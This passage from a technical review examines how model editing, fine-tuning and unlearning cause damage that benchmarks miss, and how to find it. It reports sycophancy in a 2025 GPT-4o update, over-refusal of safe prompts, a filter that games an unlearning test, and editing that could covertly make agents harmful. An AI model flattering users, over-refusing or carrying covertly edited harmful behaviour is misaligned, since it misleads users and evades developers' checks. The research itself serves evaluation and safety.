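In Mai and Kaczér's experiments, random harmless data reduced the rate of misbehaviour after a cue even without added context, by 70 per cent for security advice, 40 per cent for legal advice and 23 per cent for medical advice. These reductions may be less reliable than they look, because about 40 per cent of the untreated models' answers after a cue were incoherent and were excluded from the calculation. Dubiński and colleagues also conclude that mixing can be worthwhile, as long as developers don't take good behaviour on standard questions as proof that the model is safe.

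The benefit of random harmless data depends on how often prompts contain the cue. At the rates in the table, if one prompt in ten mentioned a medical situation, adding this data would lower the medical model's overall rate of misaligned answers from about 38 to 11 per cent. If nine in ten did, the rate would fall only from about 71 to 53 per cent. A customer who fine-tunes a model on medical advice probably wants it for medical users, so most prompts could contain the cue.

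## What do model editing methods preserve, and what do their tests miss?

Model editing methods preserve a layer's responses to a sample of text, usually from Wikipedia. Their standard tests mostly cover facts of the kind Wikipedia contains, so a model can pass them after losing much of its ability in mathematics or programming.

Because editing calculates the weight change with a formula, the sample's influence is easier to trace than in fine-tuning.

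### The update to one matrix

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball). In the key-value view that ROME uses, a weight matrix W maps Jordan's key to a value. To make the model answer "baseball" instead, an editing method finds a value that produces this answer and changes W so that it maps Jordan's key to that value.

Many different changes to W would work. MEMIT, a method that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can insert thousands of facts at once. It chooses the change with the smallest total squared error over the new facts and the old ones:

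Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

- Δ is the change to W.
- K₁ contains the keys of the edited facts, one in each column.
- R is the difference between the values the editor wants for those keys and the values W gives now.
- C₀ summarises the keys whose values should stay the same.

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ from a sample of text. They average k·kᵀ over the sampled keys k and multiply by a weight λ, typically 15,000. The resulting matrix is a compressed form of the preservation data that records how heavily the sampled keys use each direction in key space. The formula keeps the edit small in heavily used directions.

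ROME edits one fact at a time and uses the same statistic, here called C. As *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) sets out, its update is

Δ = (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where k* is the subject's key and v* is the new value. ROME inserts the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error on new facts as well as old ones.

MEMIT uses a sample of keys from 44 million tokens, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), although about 6,400 independent keys would be enough to make the formula work for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even a sample this large can give very little weight to the directions that a particular ability needs.

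### Unused directions and the cut-off

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced MEMIT's penalty with a stricter rule that allows edits only in directions the sampled keys do not use. These directions form the null space of the sample. The method finds them in three steps:

1. Split the table of sampled keys into independent directions (its eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how heavily the sample uses it.
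2. Discard every direction whose number is above a cut-off of 0.01.
3. Build a matrix P that removes from any update the part lying in the discarded directions.

If P maps every sampled key to exactly zero, the edited matrix returns the same values for those keys as before, no matter how large the edit is.

An example with two-number keys shows how the sample and the cut-off affect an edit. Suppose encyclopedic text produces the key (1, 0) and mathematics produces (0, 1). The fact to edit has the key (1, 1), and its value, a single number here, must rise by 1. The table shows how much each value changes, with λ at 1 and without the extra term that AlphaEdit uses to keep updates small.

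| Method | Sample | Encyclopedic value | Mathematics value | Edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99% encyclopedic, 1% mathematics | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MEMIT | half and half | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Projection, cut-off 0.02 | 99% encyclopedic, 1% mathematics | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As in the three-weight model, the choice of sample changes where the damage falls. The sample contains some mathematics, but its share of 0.01 is below the cut-off, so the projection treats the mathematics direction as unused. It protects encyclopedic text completely and puts the whole change into mathematics. With a cut-off of 0.005, neither direction would count as unused and no edit would be possible.

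Real samples present the same problem. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that the sampled keys usually extend in every direction to some degree, so the exact null space contains only zero. The cut-off creates an approximate null space, so each edit slightly disturbs the sampled keys. In their test of 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B, this disturbance kept growing under AlphaEdit and was often larger than under MEMIT.

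A strict projection can also weaken the edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that if a subject's key lies mostly in protected directions, the projection removes most of the update.

### Tests on neighbouring facts

The usual locality test uses prompts about subjects similar to the edited one. In one example from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, the edit changes Acolman Municipality's country from Mexico to Poland. The neighbourhood prompts cover the locations of Guadalajara and Cancun. The model passes a prompt if it gives "Mexico" a higher probability than "Poland".

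This standard is lenient. If an edit cut the probability of "Mexico" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raised that of "Poland" to 0.2, the model would still pass. ZsRE, the other common benchmark, tests locality with unrelated questions. For example, one edit is about which network first showed the series *Una Maid en Manhattan*, and its locality question is about the significance of the Sahara.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from each benchmark to LLaMA3-8B, in batches of 100. The table gives percentages.

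| Method | CounterFact, new fact preferred | CounterFact, neighbours correct | ZsRE, unrelated questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 89.5 | 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 32.6 |

AlphaEdit seems to cause no damage on ZsRE, but on CounterFact it lost more than 21 points on neighbouring facts, many of them about places that Wikipedia covers well. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, and only for the sampled keys, so it doesn't ensure that the model retains neighbouring facts.

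The size of the sample matters too. When Fang and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the score on neighbours fell from 67.9 to 56.1, while the share of successful edits fell only from 98.9 to 95.2. A developer who checked only whether the edits worked would have seen little difference.

Liu and colleagues' method, BetaEdit, adds MEMIT's penalty back to the projection and regularly extends the protection to facts it has already edited. They tested it more strictly, counting a neighbouring fact as correct only if the right answer was the model's top choice. LLaMA3 did so on 21.8 per cent of prompts before editing, 15.1 per cent after 5,000 edits and 10.2 per cent after 10,000. Over the second 5,000 edits, accuracy on neighbouring facts therefore fell by about a third, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 59.0 to 57.4.

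Tests can also check whether an edit damages other correct answers to the same question. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) does this for models that rank possible answers to queries about a database of facts. It counts a fact as damaged if it drops out of the top k answers. It checks three groups: facts that depend directly on the edited parameters, other correct answers to the same query, and answers to other queries about the same relation. The models tested are not language models, but a language model could lose facts in the same way. For example, after an edit that adds one film to an actor's credits, it might no longer name another.

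### Facts that should change with the edit

Some facts should change along with the edited one, and researchers call these changes ripple effects. If an edit places Acolman in Poland, for example, the capital of its country should change to Warsaw. A locality test that required every other answer to stay the same would count correct ripple effects as damage, and the penalty on old keys may also make them less likely.

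Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and MEMIT on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine an edited fact with at least one other. On GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, AlphaEdit scored 5.0 and MEMIT scored 3.4, rising to 9.1 and 6.1 when the model could reason in steps. On CounterFact, both methods successfully edited more than 98 per cent of the facts. The low MQuAKE scores may partly reflect GPT-J's weak reasoning, since Fang and colleagues don't report how well it answered such questions before editing. But they still show that inserting a single-sentence fact doesn't make a model use it to answer other questions that depend on it.

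The usual measure of fluency can't detect such failures either, because it only measures repetition. After being edited to say that Lower Assam is in Romania, GPT2-XL wrote fluently but wrongly that Bari, a city in Italy, was the capital of Romania. The unedited model might have made the same mistake, but a fluency score would miss it in either case.

### General ability after one edit or thousands

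Work before 2025 had already shown that editing could ruin a model. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Moir* and describe a case where a single editing pass changed less than 1 per cent of LLaMA-1's parameters and drove its accuracy on unrelated tasks close to zero. They also describe experiments in which long series of MEMIT edits eliminated mathematical problem-solving ability.

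AlphaEdit seemed to prevent the loss of general ability that older editing methods cause. Fang and colleagues used it to edit LLaMA3, then tested the model on MMLU and five language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. Scores held steady through 3,000 edits, while those for older methods approached zero after 2,000. None of the six tests required the model to write code or work through a mathematics problem.

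Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiments and continued to 10,000 edits. They confirmed the early stability, but after roughly 5,000 edits LLaMA3-8B declined sharply:

- Its MMLU score (an F1 score, from 0 to 1) fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.
- Its BoolQ score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.
- On XSTest, which here included unsafe prompts to refuse as well as safe ones to answer, it held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped steeply.

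The edits concerned ordinary facts, so the XSTest result suggests that routine factual updates can damage safety training. The combined score doesn't show whether the model started refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones, or producing text that fitted neither category.

Suresh and Hariharan found that GPT-J's rate of successful edits fell to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits, no better than chance on this test, but was back at 98 per cent at 10,000. They leave open whether the model recovered or the evaluation went wrong. They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the probability-based scores matched the published ones. They traced part of the problem to a possible fault in the released code, but the text remained poor after they worked around it.

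Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit failed sooner when they made edits one at a time instead of in batches. After 5,000 CounterFact edits, LLaMA3 no longer gave the right answer to any edited fact. Its MMLU score in a closely related test was 10, which is what a model gets on this measure by choosing the same letter for every question. MEMIT, with similar protection for earlier edits, still succeeded on 87.1 per cent of the edits, so AlphaEdit's stricter projection was not always safer.

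Standard benchmarks also make editing easier than it would be in practice. *BetaEdit* notes that they usually give each edit its own subject, so the edited keys overlap little. Liu and colleagues instead attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits to LLaMA3, a history-aware editor succeeded on 54.7 per cent of facts, compared with 96.8 per cent when the edits were attached to the subject. The model's MMLU score was also lower, at 49.5 compared with 60.1. With last-word edits, the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) also found that editing methods had limited effectiveness under realistic conditions, and it argues that locality tests are too narrow to capture the side effects.

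Measuring perplexity on a small set of texts is a check for collapse that takes less compute. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) uses it because high perplexity tends to accompany failures on other tasks. It can catch a model that no longer writes coherent text, but it is a weaker check on one that still writes well and can't do arithmetic.

### Replacing the Wikipedia sample

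Kwon and colleagues tested whether such selective losses come from the preserved text. They kept the editor the same and changed only the text used to compute the table C₀. They show that, for this family of editors, the text can affect the update only through C₀, so any difference in damage must come from a difference in that table.

The table shows percentage accuracy after 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-Instruct, whose pretraining data is public. Dolma is a large public collection of pretraining text.

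| Preserved sample | MMLU | HumanEval, programming | GSM8K, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Wikipedia sample | 52.7 | 14.0 | 35.2 |
| Wikipedia text from Dolma | 55.0 | 23.2 | 37.8 |
| OLMo's full pretraining mix | 55.2 | 23.8 | 48.5 |

Kwon and colleagues attribute the losses to Wikipedia's lack of code and mathematics. The mathematics scores fit this explanation, since most of the improvement came from adding text from outside Wikipedia. The programming scores don't fit it well, because nearly all of their improvement came from replacing one Wikipedia sample with another. Something other than subject matter, such as the date or formatting of the text, must also affect the scores. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is about 15 of them.

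Their own method, Moir, has the model write its own preservation text:

1. Choose one token at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Let the model continue from that token.
3. Record the keys the model computes as it processes the text, and repeat until there are enough to estimate C₀.

The process takes about two hours per model and needs no outside data. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in batch mode, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9 per cent of GSM8K problems with this sample and 10.9 per cent with Wikipedia. Scores on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of common sense, stayed near their original levels with either sample, so a developer who relied on those two tests would have had no reason to replace Wikipedia.

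Self-generated text generally protected more than Wikipedia did, though the size of the benefit varied with the model, the editor and the number of edits. It also often matched or beat OLMo's actual pretraining mix. Kwon and colleagues suggest that instruction training had changed how the model used its keys, so the original corpus no longer represented it well.

The random token matters because instruction-tuned models tend to open with phrases such as "Certainly!" when they start from the usual beginning-of-text marker. Kwon and colleagues combined six general tests into a preservation score that falls towards zero if any one test collapses. After 5,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, the score was low for every sample: 0.155 with one random token, 0.041 with the usual marker and 0.019 with four random tokens. After 1,000 edits, the usual marker had scored slightly higher than one random token (0.932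 against 0.908), so the random token's advantage appeared only as the damage accumulated.

Kwon and colleagues test knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, but not refusals or safety, so their results can't show whether self-generated text would have prevented the decline on XSTest. They also warn that a model whose training has made its output very uniform may rarely write text that uses its more specialised abilities. A sample of its text would then underrepresent those abilities, much as Wikipedia underrepresents mathematics.

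An edited model may score low on GSM8K because it no longer writes out solutions step by step, not because it has lost its mathematical reasoning. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the model is equally useless for the task either way.

### Editing harmful behaviour

Developers could also use editing for detoxification, changing a few weights so that a model stops producing harmful text. Fang and colleagues and *CrispEdit* (2026) both suggest safety as a future application. *CrispEdit* moves weights only in directions that hardly change a loss measuring the model's capabilities. This resembles the Fisher argument about KL penalties, and it also depends on the text someone chooses for computing that loss.

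*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) edited the ethical behaviour of AI agents, towards both kindness and harm. It checked for side effects on BoolQ and NaturalQuestions, which test knowledge, and on GSM8K and a test of logical inference, and found little disruption. The paper treats this as a danger as well as an advantage, since an attacker could make a model harmful without changing the scores that a developer would check. The four tests could also miss damage from a well-meant edit, because they include no programming tasks and no borderline requests that the edited model might wrongly refuse.

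### Safety training within a null space

Null-space projection can also constrain training that changes much more than a few facts. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it to reinforcement learning for safety. The method runs general reasoning data through the original model and records the inputs that a weight matrix receives. It then projects the safety gradients so that the update doesn't change the matrix's outputs for those inputs.

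A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's outputs on the preservation data, while an exact projection prevents them. If every trained matrix satisfies the constraint, each layer produces the same output as before for the sampled text, so the next layer receives the same input and the model's final output can't change. With an approximate null space, small errors can pass from layer to layer.

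The protection extends to new text only if that text produces internal inputs close to combinations of the sampled ones. When the sample consists of reasoning data, a new algebra problem may well meet this condition, but a poem in another language or a harmless question about poisons may not. A higher score on held-out reasoning tests would be good evidence that the method protects reasoning, but weak evidence that it protects those other abilities.

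*AlphaSteer* (2025) uses the same projection without retraining the model. It steers the model to refuse harmful requests by adding a vector to the model's activations at run time. The vector is the current activation h multiplied by a matrix Δ, which is chosen so that Δh is almost zero for a sample of benign prompts. The model should then respond to those prompts as it did before.

Borderline prompts are hard to handle. The constraint doesn't stop the steering from making the model refuse them if the benign sample contains nothing similar, but if the sample includes many, their activations may take up some of the directions that the method needs for harmful requests. Refusal training involves the same trade-off, although there the sample supplies training examples instead of limiting a matrix.

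*ALTSTEER* (2026) illustrates why tests should include borderline prompts. It reports that SafeSwitch, another steering method, controlled refusals of harmful requests well but did worse on XSTest's safe prompts. ALTSTEER's gate turns steering on only when the model's internal state resembles refusal, and performance on benign benchmarks stayed close to the original model's. Testing a null-space method on borderline prompts is informative only if those prompts were left out of the benign sample, because the projection protects the sampled prompts by construction.

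## How can damage be found when standard tests show none?

Developers can find hidden damage by comparing the changed model with its reference model on harmless questions that resemble the training data. They can also search for prompts on which only the changed model fails. Standard tests can miss this damage because they average over many questions, resemble the data used in training, or keep harmless questions apart from the material that training targeted.

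### Losses that an average hides

A model that forgets 50 facts and learns 50 others can keep the same test score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards.

On multiple-choice tests, some of these switches are luck, because a model may guess right once and wrong the next time. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost by luck as

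(1 − a_before) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent both times on 1,000 four-choice questions. The formula gives (0.3/3) · 0.3 = 0.03, or 30 lucky losses. If 80 answers switched from right to wrong, about 50 of them are real losses, although the score didn't move. The formula assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A fine-tuned model probably repeats many of its old guesses, so the correction may subtract too much.

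A model's answer can switch even when the model hasn't lost the knowledge. Some coding models that Harmon and colleagues tested would answer a question about a US president and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard for the grader to find.

Benchmarks also leave out whole kinds of ability. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7 per cent on an instruction-following test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent. This loss occurred even though at least half of the training data consisted of general examples.

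### Scores that reward fitting the test

A test also provides little evidence about damage when it resembles the data or the questions that developers used to build the method. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 per cent tested models on a set of forget questions and a set of retain questions. Five benchmarks accounted for almost half of the tests.

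Thaker and colleagues showed that a system can score well on TOFU even if its model has forgotten nothing. They built a filter that replaces the output with a refusal whenever the question or answer contains the full name of an author the model was meant to forget. The filter was right on at least 99.7 per cent of forget questions and on all retain questions.

The ECO method uses a classifier to tell hazardous questions from harmless ones. The testing software put a line naming the subject before every question, and for harmless questions that line usually contained the word "college". Without the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37 per cent, worse than guessing, because it had learned to rely on text that real users' questions would not have.

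### Forget and retain questions in one prompt

Users can ask about forgotten and retained material in the same prompt. Thaker and colleagues tested this by pairing two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forgotten authors invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model unlearned with a preference method refused the whole prompt, while a model using ECO answered both questions and so revealed information about the forgotten author. A model unlearned with gradient ascent did about as well on retained authors as when asked about them separately, although its answers were already weaker.

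*BLUR* extends the paired questions to other benchmarks and finds that gradient ascent also performs worse on them. On questions about famous people, the overlap with the original model's answers fell from 0.249 when the retain question was asked alone to 0.092 when it followed a forget question. For Harry Potter, it fell from 0.311 to 0.142. Some of the drop may come from the format, because the original model would probably also answer more briefly when asked two things at once, and there is no matching figure for it on paired prompts.

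Thaker and colleagues also introduced the test that Dang and colleagues later used, in which a virus name appears as a wrong answer. It brought RMU down to about the level of guessing. In the *BLUR* version, RMU fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, but NPO with a KL retain loss rose from 57.6 to 59.5 per cent. Dang and colleagues had seen NPO with the same retain loss fall close to chance on the same base model. The two studies used different inserted terms and training settings, and no one has tested which difference explains the contradiction. A developer should try many terms before concluding that a model is robust to them.

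### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company's checks had not stopped the launch.

Automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, users seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good judgement, and had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because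 of the positive response from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the model's reward. A model that learned to please users would do well on both the test and the reward.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its account doesn't discuss preservation data, so the case is evidence about testing, not about the choice of that data. The company has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

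### Four conditions for a knowledge hole

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for individual questions that unlearning had made a model unable to answer. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

- The question is valid and well formed.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The forget set doesn't contain the information needed to answer it.

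The last condition separates damage from intended forgetting, but it leaves out some losses that developers might regret. RMU's biology forget set consists of research papers, which include a good deal of harmless science. If one of those papers explains what COVID-19 is, a model's failure to answer that question doesn't count as a hole. RMU's developers, however, treated the loss of introductory virology as a fault.

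Ko and colleagues tested four unlearned models. Three were copies of Mistral-7B trained to forget 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The retain set was TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The algorithms were gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, NPO with the ordinary retain loss, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. The fourth was the unlearned Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers released.

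A language model built the probes by taking keywords from the forget set and writing harmless questions about them. If a forget example described mixing two chemicals into a bomb, a probe might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. This left 161 questions for the Mistral models and 105 for RMU, where the filter had removed almost nine in ten.

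A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. No answer from the original models received a 1 on the keyword questions. The table shows how often the unlearned models' answers did.

| Algorithm | Keyword questions scored 1 (%) | Searched prompts scored 1 (%) | MMLU, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
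| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 0.535, 0.512 | 0.560, 0.607 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 0.535, 0.516 | 0.560, 0.581 |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7 | 82.3 | 0.535, 0.536 | 0.560, 0.575 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 0.585, 0.574 | 0.553, 0.553 |

The RMU model lost about one point on MMLU but gave the worst possible answer to 45.7 per cent of the keyword questions. With 105 questions, sampling error alone makes a rate between about 36 and 55 per cent plausible, and even 36 per cent would be far more damage than the MMLU score suggests.

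TruthfulQA scores rose for all three algorithms that used it as the retain set. A developer who also used it as the main test would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model. The damage did show up on another standard test, MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers in conversation. LLMU's score there fell from 6.70 to 5.08.

### Training a model to find failures

Keyword questions can only find damage near the forget set. To search more widely, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write prompts that the unlearned model answers badly:

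1. The generator receives a seed question connected with the forget set or the retain set and writes a new prompt.
2. The unlearned model answers it.
3. A judge model gives 0 if the prompt is invalid, 10 if the prompt is valid and the answer is gibberish, and a score in between otherwise, with more points for worse answers.
4. Training makes high-scoring prompts more likely, with bonuses for prompts that differ in wording and meaning from the others.

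They kept only the prompts that scored 10, applied the same filter as before, and removed near-duplicates. This left 75 prompts for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other models.

The work's headline result, that up to 98.7 per cent of test cases received the worst score, comes from the 75 RMU prompts. These prompts were included because RMU had already failed on them, so the figure measures how many of those failures recurred when tested (74 of 75), not how often the model fails in general. The 45.7 per cent figure comes closer to estimating that rate, at least for harmless questions built from forget-set keywords, because those questions were selected without regard to the unlearned model's answers.

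The filter also didn't check whether the original model answered the searched prompts well. The original model averaged between 5.9 and 6.2 on them in the three Mistral runs, compared with 7.3 on the keyword questions. One prompt was a question about what makes the model feel most alive, which doesn't really test knowledge.

Results from different points in the LLMU run show that the searched prompts are a poor measure of the extent of the damage. The last three columns are average scores out of 10. The original model averaged 7.26 on the keyword questions.

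| Training step | Harmful answers (%) | Keyword questions | Searched prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54 | 7.16 | 1.71 | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4 | 7.01 | 1.27 | 6.32 |
| 740 | 0 | 3.45 | 1.13 | 5.08 |

At step 400, the model answered keyword questions almost as well as the original, but the search still found prompts that it answered terribly. The keyword score collapsed only between steps 600 and 740, as harmful answers on the 50 forget examples fell from two (4 per cent) to none. A developer who accepted those two harmful answers could have avoided most of the measured damage, at least in this run.

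For the Mistral models, the search found failures in unexpected places, on prompts about subjects such as cooking, folklore and entertainment. The model trained with gradient ascent and KL repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. RMU's failures were on topics close to viruses and vaccines. One possible reason for the difference is that Wikipedia text protected more subjects than a few hundred questions about misconceptions did, but the algorithms and base models also differed.

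The amount of damage varied widely between runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the weights, an average of 24 per cent of answers to keyword questions scored 1, and the average score was 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. Three judge models gave similar results, so most of the variation came from training, not grading.

### Adding the failures to the retain set

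Ko and colleagues first tried the obvious repair, fine-tuning the finished LLMU model on the questions it now failed, with no loss term to keep the harmful knowledge out. The average score on keyword questions rose from 3.45 to 7.49 with the ordinary training loss and to 7.23 with a KL loss. But the model also began giving harmful answers to the forget set again, in 10 per cent of cases with the ordinary loss and 90 per cent with the KL loss.

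Related text can undo unlearning even when it contains none of the forgotten answers. In *BLUR*, after unlearning with NPO, a model's answers about Harry Potter had an overlap of 0.280 with the original model's. Fine-tuning on paragraphs about the character raised the overlap to 0.492, compared with 0.334 for general text about wizards and magic and 0.286 for meaningless Latin.

Ko and colleagues then put prompts that exposed failures into the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the beginning. The new retain set had 600 prompts found by the search, 100 keyword questions and 117 questions from TruthfulQA, so its size stayed at 817. They searched the resulting model for new prompts that exposed failures, replaced the previous 600 with some of these, and repeated the process. Each round continued until the model gave no harmful answers to the forget set.

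| Round | Average score, keyword questions | Keyword questions scored 1 (%) | Newly searched prompts scored 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original retain set | 3.45 | 38.5 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 8.1 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 27.6 | 91.7 |

The first round of repair worked fairly well near the forget set. Judging by the published averages, the 61 keyword questions left out of the retain set improved as much as the 100 in it, from about 3.5 to 6.2. The average for the searched prompts rose only from 1.11 to 2.25, although the model had trained on them.

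After the second round, the model did worse on keyword questions than before any repair, even though the retain set still contained the same 100 questions. Repeated runs of LLMU can differ by several points, so these changes may be partly due to chance.

Ko and colleagues conclude that repairing some failures creates others. Their evidence shows that failures remained after each round, but not that the repair caused them. The search had found terrible answers even in a model with little measurable damage. Testing the newly found prompts on the model from the previous round would be a simple way to tell new failures from old ones, but no one did this.

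### Old response patterns on harmless topics

A harmless prompt on a completely different topic can still call for an answer similar in form to those in the forget set. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with models that process images and text. The approach resembles using prompts that imitate bad fine-tuning data, but it aims to find lost abilities.

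GPT-4o took harmful answers from the forget set and removed their content, leaving patterns such as an introduction followed by numbered steps, or phrases like "fill A with B". It then wrote harmless prompts that used those patterns. In one, a user wants to open a stubborn jar, has considered smashing the lid with a wooden spoon and prying the rim with a knife, and asks for other methods. To vary the subjects, You et al. paired 15 areas of life with 10 kinds of task. They made 800 prompts of four types, covering whole answer templates, individual phrases, unfinished procedures and lists of methods.

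The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe questions about images, and the retain set contained as many ordinary science questions. In the table, attack success is the percentage of unsafe requests that the model answered harmfully. MM-Vet tests general ability with images, POPE tests whether the model reports objects that aren't there, and quality is the average score out of 10 on the 800 harmless prompts.

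| Model | Unlearning | Attack success (%) | MM-Vet | POPE | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 65.0 | 23.8 | 84.7 | 7.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | gradient ascent with KL | 60.3 | 24.2 | 84.2 | 2.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | training on "I don't know" | 5.4 | 23.4 | 82.6 | 3.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 84.5 | 1.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 17.0 | 47.3 | 86.2 | 7.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | gradient ascent with KL | 24.8 | 53.1 | 80.4 | 7.13 |
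| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | training on "I don't know" | 5.6 | 56.9 | 80.4 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 79.0 | 1.19 |

RMU made LLaVA answer almost all of the harmless prompts very badly, while its MM-Vet score rose slightly. You et al. did not select these prompts because the model failed on them, so the average scores are better evidence of widespread damage than scores on the prompts Ko et al. found by searching for failures. The averages also fit Chang and Lee's finding that a model can get worse at answering questions because they share a form with the forget set.

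The figures in You et al. include exceptions to their claim that such holes are a systematic result of unlearning. Gradient ascent with KL hardly affected quality on Qwen, though it also failed to make the model safer. Both models scored zero on all three standard tests after NPO, so the damage was obvious. On LLaVA, RMU cut the score on VizWiz, a test that uses photographs taken by blind people, from 39.6 to 31.7, which a careful developer would have noticed.

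The proposed remedy, SPAR, is meant to keep general response patterns out of the forget loss. On LLaVA, it restored quality to 7.07 with no successful attacks. On Qwen, it preserved quality but raised attack success from 17.0 to 80.3 per cent.

### Comparing answers before and after training

All the probes so far begin with a guess about where the damage might be. Another approach is to give both models the same varied prompts and look for any consistent difference. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate this in four steps:

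1. Sort prompts into groups by meaning and have both models answer them freely.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and have it describe a difference between the models.
3. Have another language model use that description to judge which model wrote each of a set of new answers.
4. Keep the description only if it works better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

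In a trial, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, and on average 65 per cent of the prompt groups revealed it. Fine-tuning may cause much subtler changes than such an instruction does.

The choice of prompts limits this method too. For an unlearned model, it found almost no differences with two collections of prompts and about ten with a third. A developer who used only the first two would have concluded that unlearning changed almost nothing. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* addresses this by letting an AI agent write its own prompts and follow up on what it finds.

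Rare behaviour is hard to find with any set of prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 attempts have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath make such answers more common by exaggerating the effect of training. At each token, they calculate

amplified score = score after + α · (score after − score before)

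where the scores are the numbers a model turns into probabilities, and α sets the strength. With α at 1, a token whose probability rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 gets a probability of about 1 in 10, before rescaling makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

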